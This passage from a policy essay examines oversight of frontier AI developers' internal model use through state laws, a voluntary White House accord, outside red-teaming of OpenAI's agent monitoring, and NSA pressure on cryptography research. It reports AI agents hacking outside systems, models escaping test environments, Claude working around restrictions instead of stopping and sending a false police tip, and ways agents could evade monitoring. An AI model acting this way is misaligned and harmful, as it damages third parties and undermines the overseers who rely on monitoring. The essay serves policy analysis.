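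California's SB 53 is much clearer, because it explicitly mentions internal use. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they review the risks before using a model extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

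SB 53 reduces the incentive to hide a model, since the developer has duties whether or not it releases the model. But the duties are light. The developer writes its own framework and assesses its own risks, summaries of those assessments are exempt from public-records requests, and California sends no inspectors. The detailed report on each new model is due only when the developer releases that model.

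The definition of an incident is narrow as well. A developer that loses control of a model must report this only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face.

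The laws in New York and Illinois are similar, but from 2028 Illinois's auditors could check whether a company's internal practice matches its published framework. No American law requires this yet. The strongest controls on internal use are still proposals. For example, Amodei's principles for a federal law and California's SB 27 would both make developers wait before using a new model in research.

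### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers internal work more directly than most laws do, but companies follow it voluntarily. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to start using it the same day. The accord applies to companies that train frontier models as well as those that release them, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

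- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same kind of check.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

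A company that did all this well would probably be safer. The accord asks for outside checks before release, which California doesn't require, and for a way to get bad news to the board. Access to the board matters because a company's safety staff may not be able to make executives listen. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that on the day of the signing The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

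The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord states that laws might eventually make sense, but not when or what they should require. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

Recent incidents at the signatory companies had shown why outside checks might be useful. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. The accord gives the public no way to find out whether the companies keep their promises. A company that broke them might face a lawsuit for misleading customers or investors, but only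 if someone outside the company learned what had happened.

### What outsiders have found with permission

In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, one of the most detailed outside reviews of a frontier developer's internal work. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks with deep access to the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. They also found that, when the review began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, which train models by rewarding them for completing tasks.

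OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Two people had exposed a large gap in three weeks, and the company closed it within months. This is encouraging evidence for outside review, but less encouraging about developers' ability to notice such gaps themselves. OpenAI already had good reason to check these runs, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

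Without OpenAI's consent, the reviewers would have learned almost nothing. Satellite images can't show whether software is monitoring a training run, and customers never use the models involved. The EU can now demand documents and evaluate models, but its officials would have had to know what to ask about. An employee could have reported the gap, but finding the ways around the monitoring would probably have taken an expert with time to probe it.

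Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thought the effects were minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, outsiders had the evidence but couldn't tell that an AI model had produced it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had already released, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned where it came from only after Anthropic told them. They called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The victim of a larger intrusion can sometimes detect it without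 help, but may not be able to tell that an AI model was responsible or which company was running it.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee, could find such problems sooner. They don't have to rely on what the company chooses to show them during a short visit. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026 and wrote in November that the company had begun working with its first evaluators. It is too early to judge the arrangement by its results.

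Amodei thinks voluntary steps like this can spread through a "race to the top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He also notes that the White House Accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord's version is weaker because its outside auditors don't have to work inside the company or have an employee's access.

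When openness is voluntary, the most open companies can look the most dangerous. The public knows about gaps in OpenAI's monitoring because OpenAI let reviewers in, and about the false tip because Anthropic admitted it. A company that investigated nothing would have nothing embarrassing to report, so its record would look cleaner, and investors and customers might reward it for secrecy. A rule that gave evaluators similar access to every frontier developer would largely remove this disadvantage. It would also let the public compare companies, which nobody can do from a few voluntary reports.

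### The NSA and code-breaking research

A government can also influence unreleased work without passing a law. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. Google made some progress too. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the three companies had not broken this encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

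People familiar with the matter told The New York Times that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, adds that Google nearly stopped such work in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

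The accounts don't entirely agree. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all three companies had complied. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026). Three days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had issued a joint statement that neither confirmed nor denied a pause (Anthropic, 2026). The two companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security and consulted the government closely about what to disclose. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks.

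The companies seem to have had mixed feelings about the government's role. In their statement, they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But in a podcast released the next day, Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how companies carry out such sensitive work and who sees the results.

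A pause could help if China might otherwise steal the findings, which was one fear among intelligence officials. It would not stop a Chinese developer from finding the same weaknesses independently. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause used up about two thirds of the lead in this kind of research, or between about a fifth and a third if the lead is six to nine months, as Dan Wang estimates.

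These fractions may overstate how much defenders lose. Companies can start replacing the weakened encryption without knowing any more about how to attack it, because standards designed to resist quantum computers already exist and the discoveries don't affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. If a Chinese developer really is only 90 days behind, it could find the weaknesses before then, so faster switching would probably do more good than a longer pause.

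A pause that also covered research on the new standards would be harder to defend. Cryptographers trust a method after many people have tried and failed to break it, and AI models can now do much of that work. If American developers stopped testing those standards, the pause could be counterproductive in the strict sense, because the whole internet might move to encryption with a flaw that only a foreign developer had found.

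### Influence that nobody can check

The episode is good evidence that concentration makes AI easier to control. The NSA had to deal with only three companies, which volunteered their findings. Within weeks, it apparently got at least some of the restraint it wanted on research that no product had yet revealed. The public benefited too, because the NSA issued a warning sooner than the companies expected and told organisations how to replace the weak encryption. VandeHei calls this "smart, proactive thinking", and argues that no other federal agency has the staff and skill to test the best models.

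VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". A company may still use a model internally when the government keeps it from release, and the public can't see what the model does there or what conditions the government has set.

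Some of the secrecy is official policy. In 2026 an executive order told agencies to develop a classified way to test advanced models' hacking ability and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office. The letter argues that open findings help the whole field. Publishing exactly how a model can break into a power station would be reckless, but the government could disclose how many models it had tested and how many it had restricted.

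Informal influence also lacks the usual protections against bad decisions. Outsiders can't tell whether the government treated competing companies alike, how long a restriction will last or whether it was necessary. A company might also find it hard to refuse. Defense One reported that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax limits on some military uses of its models, and that a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. That was a separate dispute, and the NSA continued to use Anthropic's models, but other companies will have noticed how the Pentagon responded. The NSA also has conflicting interests, because a weakness in encryption that harms the public can help it spy.

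The NSA is now considering wider restrictions. According to Geo News, these include security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, a first look for the NSA at important findings, and limits on what customers can do. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be legal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Clearances could exclude many foreign researchers, and one source said some might lose access to their own work.

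American patent law already has rules for secrecy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can stop an inventor from publishing an invention that might harm national security. An order lasts for up to a year unless the government renews it, and the inventor can appeal and claim compensation. Congress could give an agency a similar power over dangerous AI research, with time limits, independent review and a yearly count of the orders. This would be slower than phoning three companies to ask for their cooperation, though an emergency order could take effect at once and go to a court afterwards. An order would also bind any other company that didn't want to cooperate. The agency would still need to find out about the research, which at present depends mostly on developers choosing to report it.
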